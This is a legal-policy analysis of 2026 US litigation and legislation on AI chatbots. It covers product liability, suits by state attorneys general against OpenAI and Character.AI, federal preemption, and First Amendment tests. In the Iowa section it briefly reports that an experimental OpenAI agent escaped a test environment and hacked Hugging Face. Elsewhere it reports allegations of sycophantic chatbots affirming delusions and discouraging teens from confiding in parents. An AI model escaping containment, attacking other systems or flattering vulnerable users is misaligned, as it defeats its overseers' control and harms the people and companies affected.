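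The families reply that OpenAI designs ChatGPT once and distributes it to millions of people, much as a manufacturer does. A user cannot inspect the model or negotiate over its features. The company can test it before release and spread the cost of injuries across all its customers. These are common reasons for holding manufacturers strictly liable, and they apply to software about as well as to physical products.

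Judge Conway's distinction between design and expression works for some features. A missing age check is a design matter, and nobody needs to read a conversation to identify it. Sycophancy is much harder to classify. The families call it a design choice because training makes the model likely to agree with its users. But they can show the harm only by pointing to particular replies, such as one that tells a delusional man he is right. A court that follows *Garcia* would have to decide whether the man is suing over the training or over the words.

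If the families lose this argument, they can still sue for negligence. They would then need evidence of what OpenAI knew about the risks and which safeguards it rejected, and most of that evidence is in the company's files. A company that tested its chatbot carefully and still missed a danger could win a negligence case but might lose under strict liability.

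## What do state attorneys general accuse chatbot companies of?

State attorneys general mainly accuse chatbot companies of telling families that a dangerous product is safe. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and by the end of November at least twelve states had sued OpenAI. Most of these suits rely on general consumer protection laws, so the states did not have to wait for their new chatbot laws to take effect.

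### How a state can sue without a chatbot law

Every state has a law against deceptive or unfair business practices, which its attorney general can enforce in court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI sets out that state's two main tests:

- **Deceptive:** a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment.
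- **Unfair:** a practice offends public policy and is unethical or substantially harmful to consumers. Florida says the harm must be greater than the benefits, and consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it.

Neither test requires a state to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of many families' suits. To show deception, Florida needs evidence that OpenAI's promises were likely to mislead parents.

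Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, including violations that the company should have known about. As with the chatbot laws, the total depends on how a court counts violations. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation per child, the maximum could be hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Kentucky sues Character.AI's maker

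Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies in Franklin Circuit Court on January 8. According to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026), he called the chatbot "dangerous" and said it exploits children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones. He asked the court to forbid the company from misleading people about Character.AI.

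The suit was also Kentucky's first under its new data privacy law. Dolen and Pinto (2026) note in *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* that the law had taken effect only eight days earlier. The privacy claim may therefore have covered very little conduct at first, but the consumer protection claim was not limited in this way.

Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes Kentucky's complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own laws. Federal regulators had moved more slowly. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, but such an inquiry gathers information without accusing any company of breaking the law.

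### Florida's ten counts against OpenAI

On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Florida law allows this if an officer directed or knowingly permitted deceptive practices, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* by theinnovationattorney. Attorney General James Uthmeier told reporters that Altman had been "very central" to pushing some of the most harmful features, the Miami Herald reports.

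Four of the ten counts fall under the consumer protection law. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, two product liability claims, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which means harm to the health or safety of the community. For most of these six, Florida has to show that ChatGPT caused actual harm, so it will face some of the same arguments over causation as the families. For the product liability claims, it will also have to persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product.

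Florida objects to OpenAI's statements about safety and reliability. OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and called safety "core to our mission". Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", and advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a farm and a family tamale business. Florida says OpenAI never mentioned in the advertisements that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

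Some of these statements are easier to challenge than others. Courts often treat vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on, and OpenAI could make that argument about its statements on its mission and "experts in your pocket". The statement about teens is more specific, and a parent might well rely on it, but OpenAI could argue that a product can "help" keep teenagers safe without protecting every one of them.

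Florida's complaint describes many harms, including suicides, shootings, delusions, bad medical and tax advice, addiction and a decline in critical thinking. Much of the evidence comes from news reports and other people's lawsuits, and some of it may not concern ChatGPT. In one example, a researcher posing as a teenage girl said she was hearing voices and thinking of going into the woods, and a chatbot replied that the trip sounded like fun. Florida took this example from a Stanford article about AI companions and does not say that the chatbot was ChatGPT.

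The claim about cognitive decline is also weaker than it sounds. Florida cites research in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity and remembered less of what they had written. This is good evidence that people think less about an essay when a chatbot helps write it, but much weaker evidence of lasting damage.

Florida wants penalties, damages and a court order to stop the alleged deception. On September 28, it also asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists that request as under deliberation.

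### The claims about children's data

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It applies to services directed at children and to other services that have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's information.

Florida alleges that ChatGPT collects information even from users without an account, and that a child can register with a false birth date. It argues that violating COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, is an unfair practice under state law. Florida expressly disclaims any federal claim, which probably makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

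Florida will have the most trouble proving actual knowledge. It infers that knowledge partly from widespread reporting that preteens use ChatGPT. OpenAI could learn from those reports that it has young users, but not which ones they are. OpenAI's age estimates could be much better evidence if they show that the company identified particular users as children and kept collecting their data.

Private plaintiffs have raised similar complaints. Bernard and Hendrix report that a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in federal court in California on October 13 over the company's acquisition of children's data. Families cannot sue under COPPA, so private cases like this one must rely on other laws.

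### Eight more states on October 14

The next day, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but they are separate cases, so eight judges could reach different results.

Bernard and Hendrix say the main charge is the same one Florida made, that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states accuse OpenAI of creating a false appearance of safety through, among other things, its largely abandoned nonprofit status, an unfulfilled promise to spend more computing power on safety research, and an age rating of 12 or 13 and over for its app. They also say whistleblowers had warned the company.

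The details vary by state. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arkansas and Montana accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting data from children and teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). Montana brings claims under its privacy law.

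Iowa added a count about autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July, an experimental OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company had failed to check whether the environment was isolated, and demanded answers. Fifteen states joined the demand, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

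The hack was serious, but it doesn't fit easily into a consumer protection case, because no family in Iowa was using the experimental model and the company it attacked was not a consumer misled by an advertisement. The hack is more useful as evidence that OpenAI's general promises about safety were untrue.

The eight states want penalties, damages, data deletion and changes to how ChatGPT works. Stanciuc reports that they also want a conditional ban on OpenAI developing models that can improve themselves. None of the twelve companion chatbot laws contains a similar ban.

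The campaign is less partisan than its membership suggests. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans and Arizona's is a Democrat, but Democrats in New York and California were already leading a separate investigation of OpenAI, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties had signed a letter urging AI companies to protect children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*.

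### Texas, California and Oregon

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on October 23 under the state's consumer protection law and a law on children's online safety. WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026) reports that Paxton wants independent safety reviews, $10,000 per violation and a ban on ChatGPT for minors in Texas.

Paxton was running for the US Senate at the time. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, was financially backing his campaign. This is a good reason to check Paxton's claims carefully, but states without that connection had already made many of the same claims.

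California and Oregon, both with Democratic attorneys general, followed in November. California alleges deceptive safety claims and a public nuisance. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026) announced a $2.035 billion suit accusing OpenAI of endangering children and lying to parents. That sum equals 81,400 violations at $25,000 each, the maximum penalty under Oregon's consumer protection law.

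### OpenAI's answer

In response to the eight suits, OpenAI said that no system can be perfect and that ChatGPT has protections for young people "that many other AI products lack". It named parental controls, break reminders and stricter settings for teenagers. In August it released a teen version of ChatGPT that combines several of these protections, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

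These safeguards matter most for the requested court orders, because a judge may see less need to order a change that OpenAI has already made. They are less useful for defending statements made before August. Florida also complained in June that the parental controls OpenAI added in September 2025 work only if a family chooses to link its accounts.

Levy reports that OpenAI requires users to be at least 13 and those under 18 to have a parent's permission. The company says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. If this is right, most teenagers who use ChatGPT don't use it the way the lawsuits describe.

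But the lawsuits are mostly about teenagers who use chatbots heavily, and a low average doesn't rule out a small group of them. If 95 teenagers use ChatGPT for 5 minutes a day and another 5 use it for 3 hours, the average is still under 14 minutes.

OpenAI also wants policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This makes sense for future rules, since a teenager who dislikes ChatGPT's restrictions can switch to a chatbot with fewer. But it does little to answer the deception claims, because a company can be responsible for its own advertising whatever its competitors do.

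### Is this another Meta case?

States used a similar strategy earlier against Meta, which 42 attorneys general sued in 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger protections for children. The settlement ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state.

Bernard and Hendrix see parallels between the two sets of cases. In both, states accuse a company of making its product hard to stop using and of using children's data without proper consent. They also point to warnings from insiders as evidence that OpenAI knew about the dangers.

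The comparison is less useful for predicting what OpenAI will pay. The Meta litigation involved far more states, took about three years and had reached trial when Meta settled. The cases against OpenAI are at a much earlier stage. Florida, for example, says that apart from public statements, its allegations rest on "information and belief", meaning that it thinks they are true but has not yet proved them. The Meta settlement does not establish that the states' theory is correct.

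Because ChatGPT writes its own replies, OpenAI should find it harder than Meta to blame somebody else for the content. But addiction claims may be harder to prove against OpenAI if the typical teenager spends only a few minutes a day on ChatGPT.

Even a large settlement would bind only OpenAI. Levy notes that Meta's new safety measures did not apply to the rest of the industry, and that Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

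### Do these suits regulate by litigation?

Critics often call such lawsuits "regulation by litigation." They object that an attorney general asks a judge for rules that legislators never passed, or uses the threat of huge penalties to make a company accept those rules in a settlement.

In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's suit to influence policy whether or not the state wins. He thinks it gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows lawmakers which features they might want to ban. His prediction about other plaintiffs held up well. Seven weeks later, Texas accused OpenAI of "a web of deceit", a phrase from Florida's complaint, and repeated several of Florida's other accusations almost word for word, as the quotations in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) show.

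The objection is weak against the deception claims, because a court that punishes a false statement about a chatbot's safety is applying an existing rule that companies must tell the truth about their products. The objection is stronger against claims of unfairness, since a company may not know which safeguards a court will later think it should have had.

The objection is strongest against the most ambitious requests. A ban on ChatGPT for every minor in Texas would be a major policy decision and would disadvantage students who use it for homework. The request about self-improving models goes even further. A county judge in West Virginia is not well placed to decide what AI research a company in California may do, and seven other judges could rule differently.

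Supporters of the suits reply that someone had to act because legislators were slow. The GUARD Act had been before Congress for a year when the eight states sued. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had passed chatbot laws, but the laws don't take effect until 2027. The legislatures of Montana and Texas did not meet in 2026, and Arizona's governor vetoed a chatbot bill partly because it would have limited the state's power to sue.

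Kansas is a less clear case. Attorney General Kris Kobach testified to legislators about the dangers of chatbots, and a bill would have made it unlawful to train AI to encourage suicide or form emotional relationships, according to the Kansas Attorney General's *Small State Big Impact* (2026). Kansas is not among the twelve states with a companion chatbot law. If legislators considered a proposal and decided against it, rather than being slow to act, an attorney general should be careful about asking a judge for the same rule.

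How states pay for the suits is another concern. Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, recommended hiring a private firm for the OpenAI investigation on a contingent fee, which depends on what the state recovers. Florida also uses outside lawyers, according to Keller Postman's *Florida Files First-in-the-Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Private firms let a state with a small staff take on a large company. But a lawyer whose fee depends on the recovery has a reason to prefer a bigger payment to better safeguards, so the attorney general needs to keep control of any settlement.

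## Could federal law or the First Amendment undo the state laws?

By early December 2026, no act of Congress or court ruling was known to have undone a state chatbot law. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to fight state AI laws, but his order cannot override those laws. Free speech challenges are a bigger danger, mainly to the strictest rules, such as New York's ban on chatbots that flatter minors or offer them opinions. A requirement to give a simple notice that the chatbot is not human would probably survive.

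### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which ranks the Constitution, treaties and acts of Congress above state law. Federal agencies can also preempt state law through regulations, but only if Congress gave them the power to make those rules. An executive order instructs federal officials and doesn't bind state officials such as California's attorney general.

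ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. An operator that dropped SB 243's break reminders because of the executive order would still break the law.

Congress can override state law by saying so in a statute. Even if it doesn't, a state law can be overridden if companies cannot obey both it and federal law, if it obstructs the purpose of the federal law, or if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. All of these require a federal law, and Congress has not passed one on what chatbots tell people.

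Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave agencies these main tasks:

- **Justice Department:** create a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **Commerce Department:** publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, and make the states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money.
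- **Federal Trade Commission (FTC):** explain within 90 days when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs".
- **Federal Communications Commission (FCC):** consider a national disclosure standard for AI models once Commerce has published its list.
- **White House advisers:** write a proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

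Agencies also had to consider withholding other grants from states that would not promise to stop enforcing such laws.

### What the child safety exception covers

The order's exception for child safety applies only to the proposal for Congress, which may not recommend preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety. The order doesn't stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from putting one on its list. Many summaries suggest a much broader exception. ZwillGen, for example, says child safety is "explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts."

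Many state chatbot requirements also protect adults. California's SB 243 requires a crisis protocol for users of any age, and Washington requires reminders for adults every three hours. Even a broad reading of "child safety" might not cover these requirements.

A dispute in Utah showed that the exception gives little protection. On February 12, 2026, the White House sent the state's legislators a letter opposing HB 286, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the White House was intervening in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked, and called the approach "whack-a-mole".

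Such a letter has no legal force, but it can work because few Republican legislators want a public fight with Trump. Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, all with Republican governors, still passed chatbot laws in the following months.

### What the order produced

The Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline. It created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, according to WLF (2026), a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation by Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom.

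The task force's first success came in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to block the Colorado AI Act, a law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days after that. Because the state agreed to pause enforcement so quickly, the case is a poor guide to how a judge would rule if a state defended its law. The case also did not concern Colorado's companion chatbot law, HB 1263.

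In August, the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on using AI to make fake nude images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). This case may be a better warning for the states with chatbot laws, because the department opposed Minnesota's law even though protecting people from fake nudes is a popular cause.

In November, the Justice Department formed another task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). This task force has a much broader job than suing states.

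The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline and had still not published its list by June 22. No list is known to have appeared since. The FCC had to wait for the list, and the delay also held up the plan to withhold broadband money. Even a published list would not cancel any law, because that would take litigation, as Baker Botts explained to companies.

The FTC was also late, proposing a policy statement on July 1 by a vote of 2 to 0 and taking public comments until July 31. It is not known to have adopted a final version. The FTC argues that an AI company deceives customers if it secretly steers its model toward ideological goals they would not expect. Under this argument, a state law that requires such steering would conflict with the federal ban on deception and be "impliedly preempted".

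The FTC's main example was Colorado's AI Act, but by July the state had repealed the provision on discriminatory outcomes, Stateline reported. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) points out another weakness in the FTC's argument, which is that a company can often obey a state law without deceiving its users if it tells them it does so. The law firm adds that the FTC could still argue that state laws obstruct the federal law's purpose by making hidden steering more likely.

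Even if courts accept the FTC's theory, it applies poorly to chatbot laws. A notice that a chatbot is not human makes the conversation more truthful, and a suicide hotline's number is not ideological. A ban on flattery does change a model's output, but it often makes that output more accurate.

A group of State Attorneys General (2026) urged the FTC to drop the proposal, saying it rested on a "flawed premise" that AI output is inherently neutral and reliable. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller complained that the FTC had not identified one deceived consumer and had ignored Supreme Court rulings on free speech. If he is right about those rulings, they could also limit what states may require of chatbots.

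### Do the state laws burden interstate commerce?

The Justice Department could also argue that the state laws interfere with interstate commerce. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that states may not unduly restrict trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. The firm says it is uncertain how many AI laws this doctrine could defeat.

The argument looks weak against chatbot laws. Courts are toughest on laws that favor local companies, and these laws apply equally to companies inside and outside the state. In 2023, the Supreme Court also rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers must house pigs whose meat is sold there, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A chatbot company can usually adapt more cheaply than a pig farmer, because it can show a notice only to users in the state that requires it.

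The department would have a better case if a state tried to control conversations with no connection to that state. If a company could not tell where its users were, a New York rule might in practice determine what teenagers in Ohio could read. But companies already adapt to different state laws on gambling and privacy, so a court may not find this argument persuasive.

### Congress has not agreed on preemption

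Congress could end most of these arguments with one clause on whether federal law overrides the state laws, but it has failed to agree on one. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, partly because of concerns about child safety. Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz but abandoned the deal because she feared it would let technology companies keep exploiting children.

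The White House tried again in March 2026 with a four-page legislative framework, which the law firm Cooley (2026) describes as a call for sweeping legislation to preempt certain state AI laws. The framework left room for state child safety laws, as the December order required. Fortune (2026) reported that members of both parties had criticized Trump's effort to restrain the states, partly because they feared it would be a gift to AI companies.

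A federal chatbot law could set either a minimum or a maximum for state requirements. Suppose Congress required a break reminder every three hours. Washington State could keep its hourly notices for minors if the federal rule were a minimum, but the federal rule would replace them if it were a maximum.

The GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions, would probably set a minimum that states could add to. The bill also includes penalties for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. An operator can exclude minors and still follow a state's crisis protocol for adults, so such state duties should survive unless the version Congress passes expressly displaces them. State rules for minors would matter less because minors could not lawfully use AI companions, but those rules would still apply to general-purpose assistants outside the bill's definition of a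 companion. The full Senate is not known to have voted on the May text.

The **SAFE Bots Act** is a bigger threat to the state laws. It is part of the KIDS Act, the House's package on children's online safety. The version its sponsors introduced in December 2025 would require chatbot companies to tell minors that they are talking to AI, provide crisis resources and suggest a break after three hours. It would also override state laws on the matters it covers, replacing at least some state rules with weaker ones.

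How much state law the bill would displace depends on the clause's exact wording. Washington, for example, bans chatbots that make a child feel guilty for leaving, and the bill has no equivalent. If Congress displaced only state laws on matters the bill covers, that ban might survive. If it displaced every state law that "relates to" chatbots and minors, the ban would probably fall, because the Supreme Court has read similar words broadly in airline cases.

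By August, the House had passed its package of digital safety bills. That month, a Senate committee advanced four proposals covering chatbots and addictive design features. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Senators introduced other chatbot bills over the summer. The SAFE KIDS Act, from Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff, would create a federal framework for children's safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). A bill by Democrat Andy Kim and Republican Jon Husted would ban chatbots from having romantic interactions with children or encouraging self-harm (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)). Mullin (2026)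 argues that another proposal, the CHATBOT Act, would force one model of parenting on every family (the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*).

Broader AI bills could matter just as much. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state rules on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). The draft would preserve state laws on how companies offer and deploy AI products, which seem to include most chatbot duties, such as notices and crisis referrals. A rule that required a company to retrain its model might be preempted as a rule on development.

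A Senate draft from September could go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would override state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. The proposal is more serious than the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. It is doubtful that chatbot users would benefit from this trade, because a federal test for dangerous models might not cover whether a companion app refers a suicidal teenager to a hotline.

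Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, must start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, and some of them oppose preemption altogether. WLF quotes Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, denouncing "any and all efforts" to preempt the states. The WLF piece supports federal oversight of AI but concluded in June that a patchwork of state laws "seems inevitable".

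### How courts judge laws that affect speech

The First Amendment limits states as well as Congress, and it protects companies as well as people. It restricts laws that order someone to speak as well as laws that ban speech. How hard a law is to defend depends on which of three tests a court applies:

- **Factual disclosure:** a state can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services. The duty must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and must not be unduly burdensome. This test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements.
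- **Intermediate scrutiny:** the law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Courts usually apply this test to laws that affect speech but don't single out its subject or message.
- **Strict scrutiny:** the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. Courts apply this test to most laws that target speech for its content, and states usually lose.

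The first test has limits. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post a notice about state-funded abortions. The notice was accurate, but the test did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject.

The First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies only if they count as speech, and the judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to say they did. The Supreme Court has not decided the question either. In 2011, it gave video games full protection and struck down California's ban on selling violent ones to minors. That ruling helps chatbot companies because games also respond to what the user does. But people write a game's dialogue, while nobody at a chatbot company reads most replies before they appear.

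In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media feeds, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company still expresses its own views when it leaves decisions to an AI system. States could use that doubt to defend limits on chatbots. Companies could answer that training their models to follow detailed written principles is closer to editing than to leaving decisions to a machine.

A law that requires a notice makes the company deliver the state's message to its users, so the First Amendment applies whether or not the chatbot's other replies count as speech.

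The table ranks the main duties by legal risk. The rankings are predictions from these tests and from rulings about other technologies.

| Duty | Example | Most likely test | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | California's SB 243 | Factual disclosure | Low |
| Crisis referral | All twelve companion laws | Factual disclosure | Low |
| Repeated factual reminder | Washington's hourly notice for minors | Factual disclosure, with attention to the burden | Low to medium |
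| Warning about possible harm | SB 243's warning about minors | Factual disclosure or strict scrutiny | Medium |
| Age check | Adam's Law and New York's law on minors | Intermediate or strict scrutiny | Medium |
| Ban on certain replies | New York's ban on opinions and flattery | Strict scrutiny, if the replies are speech | High |

### Notices, reminders and warning labels

A notice that a chatbot is AI is a plainly factual disclosure about the company's own product. SB 243's general notice requirement is especially safe from a First Amendment challenge because it applies only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. A crisis referral requirement should be safe too, since few companies would object in court to giving a suicidal user a hotline number, and many already do.

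Repeating a notice makes it more burdensome. On a role-play app, an hourly reminder interrupts a story that the user knows is fiction. A company could compare it to a law requiring theaters to stop plays and announce that the actors are acting. A small line of text above the chat, like the permanent notice that Hawaii accepts, would be much less intrusive.

The advice to take a break is harder to classify because it is not a fact. It is also mild and familiar, so a court might accept it as a small burden.

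SB 243's warning that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors is easier to challenge. It is a judgment about risk, and an operator that designed its product for children might sincerely disagree with it. The words "may" and "some" make the warning hard to call false, but it could still be controversial.

The closest guides are lawsuits over mental health labels on social media. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, has challenged such laws in at least four states:

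- **Colorado:** a federal judge has blocked a law requiring notices about social media's effects on young users. The notices would have started after an hour of use in a day and reappeared every half hour.
- **Minnesota:** the state requires a mental health warning at login. By July 2026, it was asking a federal court to keep the law alive, while NetChoice argued that it turned companies into the state's "mouthpieces" (Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*).
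- **California:** NetChoice sued over AB 56, as Bilyk (2026), in *No 1st Amend exception for CA*, reported in October. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* describes a similar argument that the state may not use services as a mouthpiece.
- **New York:** NetChoice sued on November 13 over S4505, which requires "warning" messages scripted by the state, according to Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*.

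*New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label* (Mion, 2026) reports that the New York labels concern addictive features. NetChoice relied on the Colorado injunction and argued that New York was compelling companies "to speak the state's preferred message" (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

An injunction at this stage means the judge thinks the challenger will probably win, but it is not a final ruling. Still, Colorado's loss shows that a state cannot assume courts will treat every health warning as a simple fact. Researchers disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, and the companies dispute the message they would have to display.

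A ruling against the social media labels would do little damage to AI notices, because nobody disputes that ChatGPT is a machine. But it could help an operator that wanted to stop showing SB 243's warning about minors.

### Reports and risk assessments

States also require companies to write reports, and some of these requirements are at more risk than the notices. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked two of them in California. One required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The other required online services to assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content and plan how to reduce it. In both cases, the court thought the state was making companies give opinions on disputed subjects.

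SB 243's annual report is safer from a First Amendment challenge than the one about hate speech. A count of crisis referrals is factual, and a description of a crisis protocol is mostly factual. An operator might object to having to use "evidence-based methods", but that requirement governs how it measures suicidal thoughts, not what it must believe about them.

The risk assessment in Adam's Law is more vulnerable. A company must judge whether its chatbot could cause a reasonable child severe psychological harm, and then reduce the risk. This is close to the duty that the Ninth Circuit blocked.

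California can argue that Adam's Law differs from the earlier law, which made websites judge material that other people had written and might have led them to remove lawful speech. Under Adam's Law, a company tests its own product, much as a toy maker checks for loose parts. That argument is good if a court sees the chatbot as a product, but much weaker if it sees the chatbot's replies as the company's speech.

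### Age checks

The most helpful ruling for the states is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, from June 2025. The Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law that requires age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors have no right to see this material, so the state may check ages to keep it from them, and that the burden on adults was only incidental. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny.

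*Paxton* would support an age check for a chatbot that offers sexual role-play. It gives less support for an age check on a chatbot that helps with chemistry homework, because minors have a right to read about chemistry.

Under New York's law, an adult who has not passed an age check can use only the version of the chatbot meant for minors, which is not allowed to offer a personal opinion about a novel. Texas required age checks for pornography, whereas New York would require one before an adult could get a chatbot's opinion of a book. New York could reply that the adult can get almost everything else without a check, and that at least one checking method must keep the user anonymous or work without government identification.

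Adam's Law is probably easier to defend for apps, where operators can mostly rely on the phone's age signal, than for web browsers, where an adult may need a face scan.

Federal judges have disagreed about age checks on social media. In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law during an appeal, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. That November, a federal appeals court let Florida enforce limits on young teenagers' accounts, which also require age checks, because the court thought Florida was likely to win. These rulings give states some support for requiring age checks on sites other than pornography sites, but the law is not settled.

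Two other suits could affect chatbots more directly. Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, reports that NetChoice sued New York and Vermont in November. The New York suit challenges the SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive feeds for minors. If NetChoice won, the ruling might also invalidate the age-checking methods that the chatbot law borrows from that act's rules. This would not automatically invalidate the chatbot law itself, because it has its own fallback standard.

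Teenagers use social networks to speak to friends and the public, so a ban cuts them off from other people. This argument against a ban is weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot conversation is private. But that privacy also makes an identity check more sensitive, because users may be asking about an illness, their sexuality or trouble at home.

### Bans on what a chatbot may say

Some bans are fairly safe from First Amendment challenges. States may keep minors from sexual material that is harmful to them, and the First Amendment does not protect false commercial claims. A rule against a chatbot falsely telling a customer "I'm a real person" or "I'm a licensed psychologist" is therefore easy to defend.

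A ban on encouraging suicide can be struck down for covering too much speech. In 2014, Minnesota's Supreme Court reversed the convictions of a former nurse who had urged strangers online to kill themselves. It struck down the state's ban on "encouraging" or "advising" suicide as too broad, but kept the ban on assisting it. A chatbot law has a better chance because it can be limited to children and to a company's product. It would be safest if it focused on replies that urge a particular user to act or give instructions, since a ban on everything that "promotes" suicide might also cover a discussion of *Romeo and Juliet*.

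New York's bans on opinions and flattery are the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. An investigator has to read a reply to know whether it breaks these rules, which is a good sign that the rules depend on content. If a 16-year-old asks a chatbot which of two college essays is better, "The second has clearer evidence" is probably legal, but "I prefer the second" may not be, even though a human tutor could say either.

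New York has a serious argument for the ban. A chatbot has no personal preferences in the ordinary sense, so "I prefer" may mislead a child about what the chatbot is, and constant praise can keep a lonely teenager online. Protecting children is a compelling interest, but under strict scrutiny New York would have to show that narrower rules would not work. Washington has already written a narrower rule, which applies to excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use, so a judge could reasonably ask why New York needed to ban all flattery.

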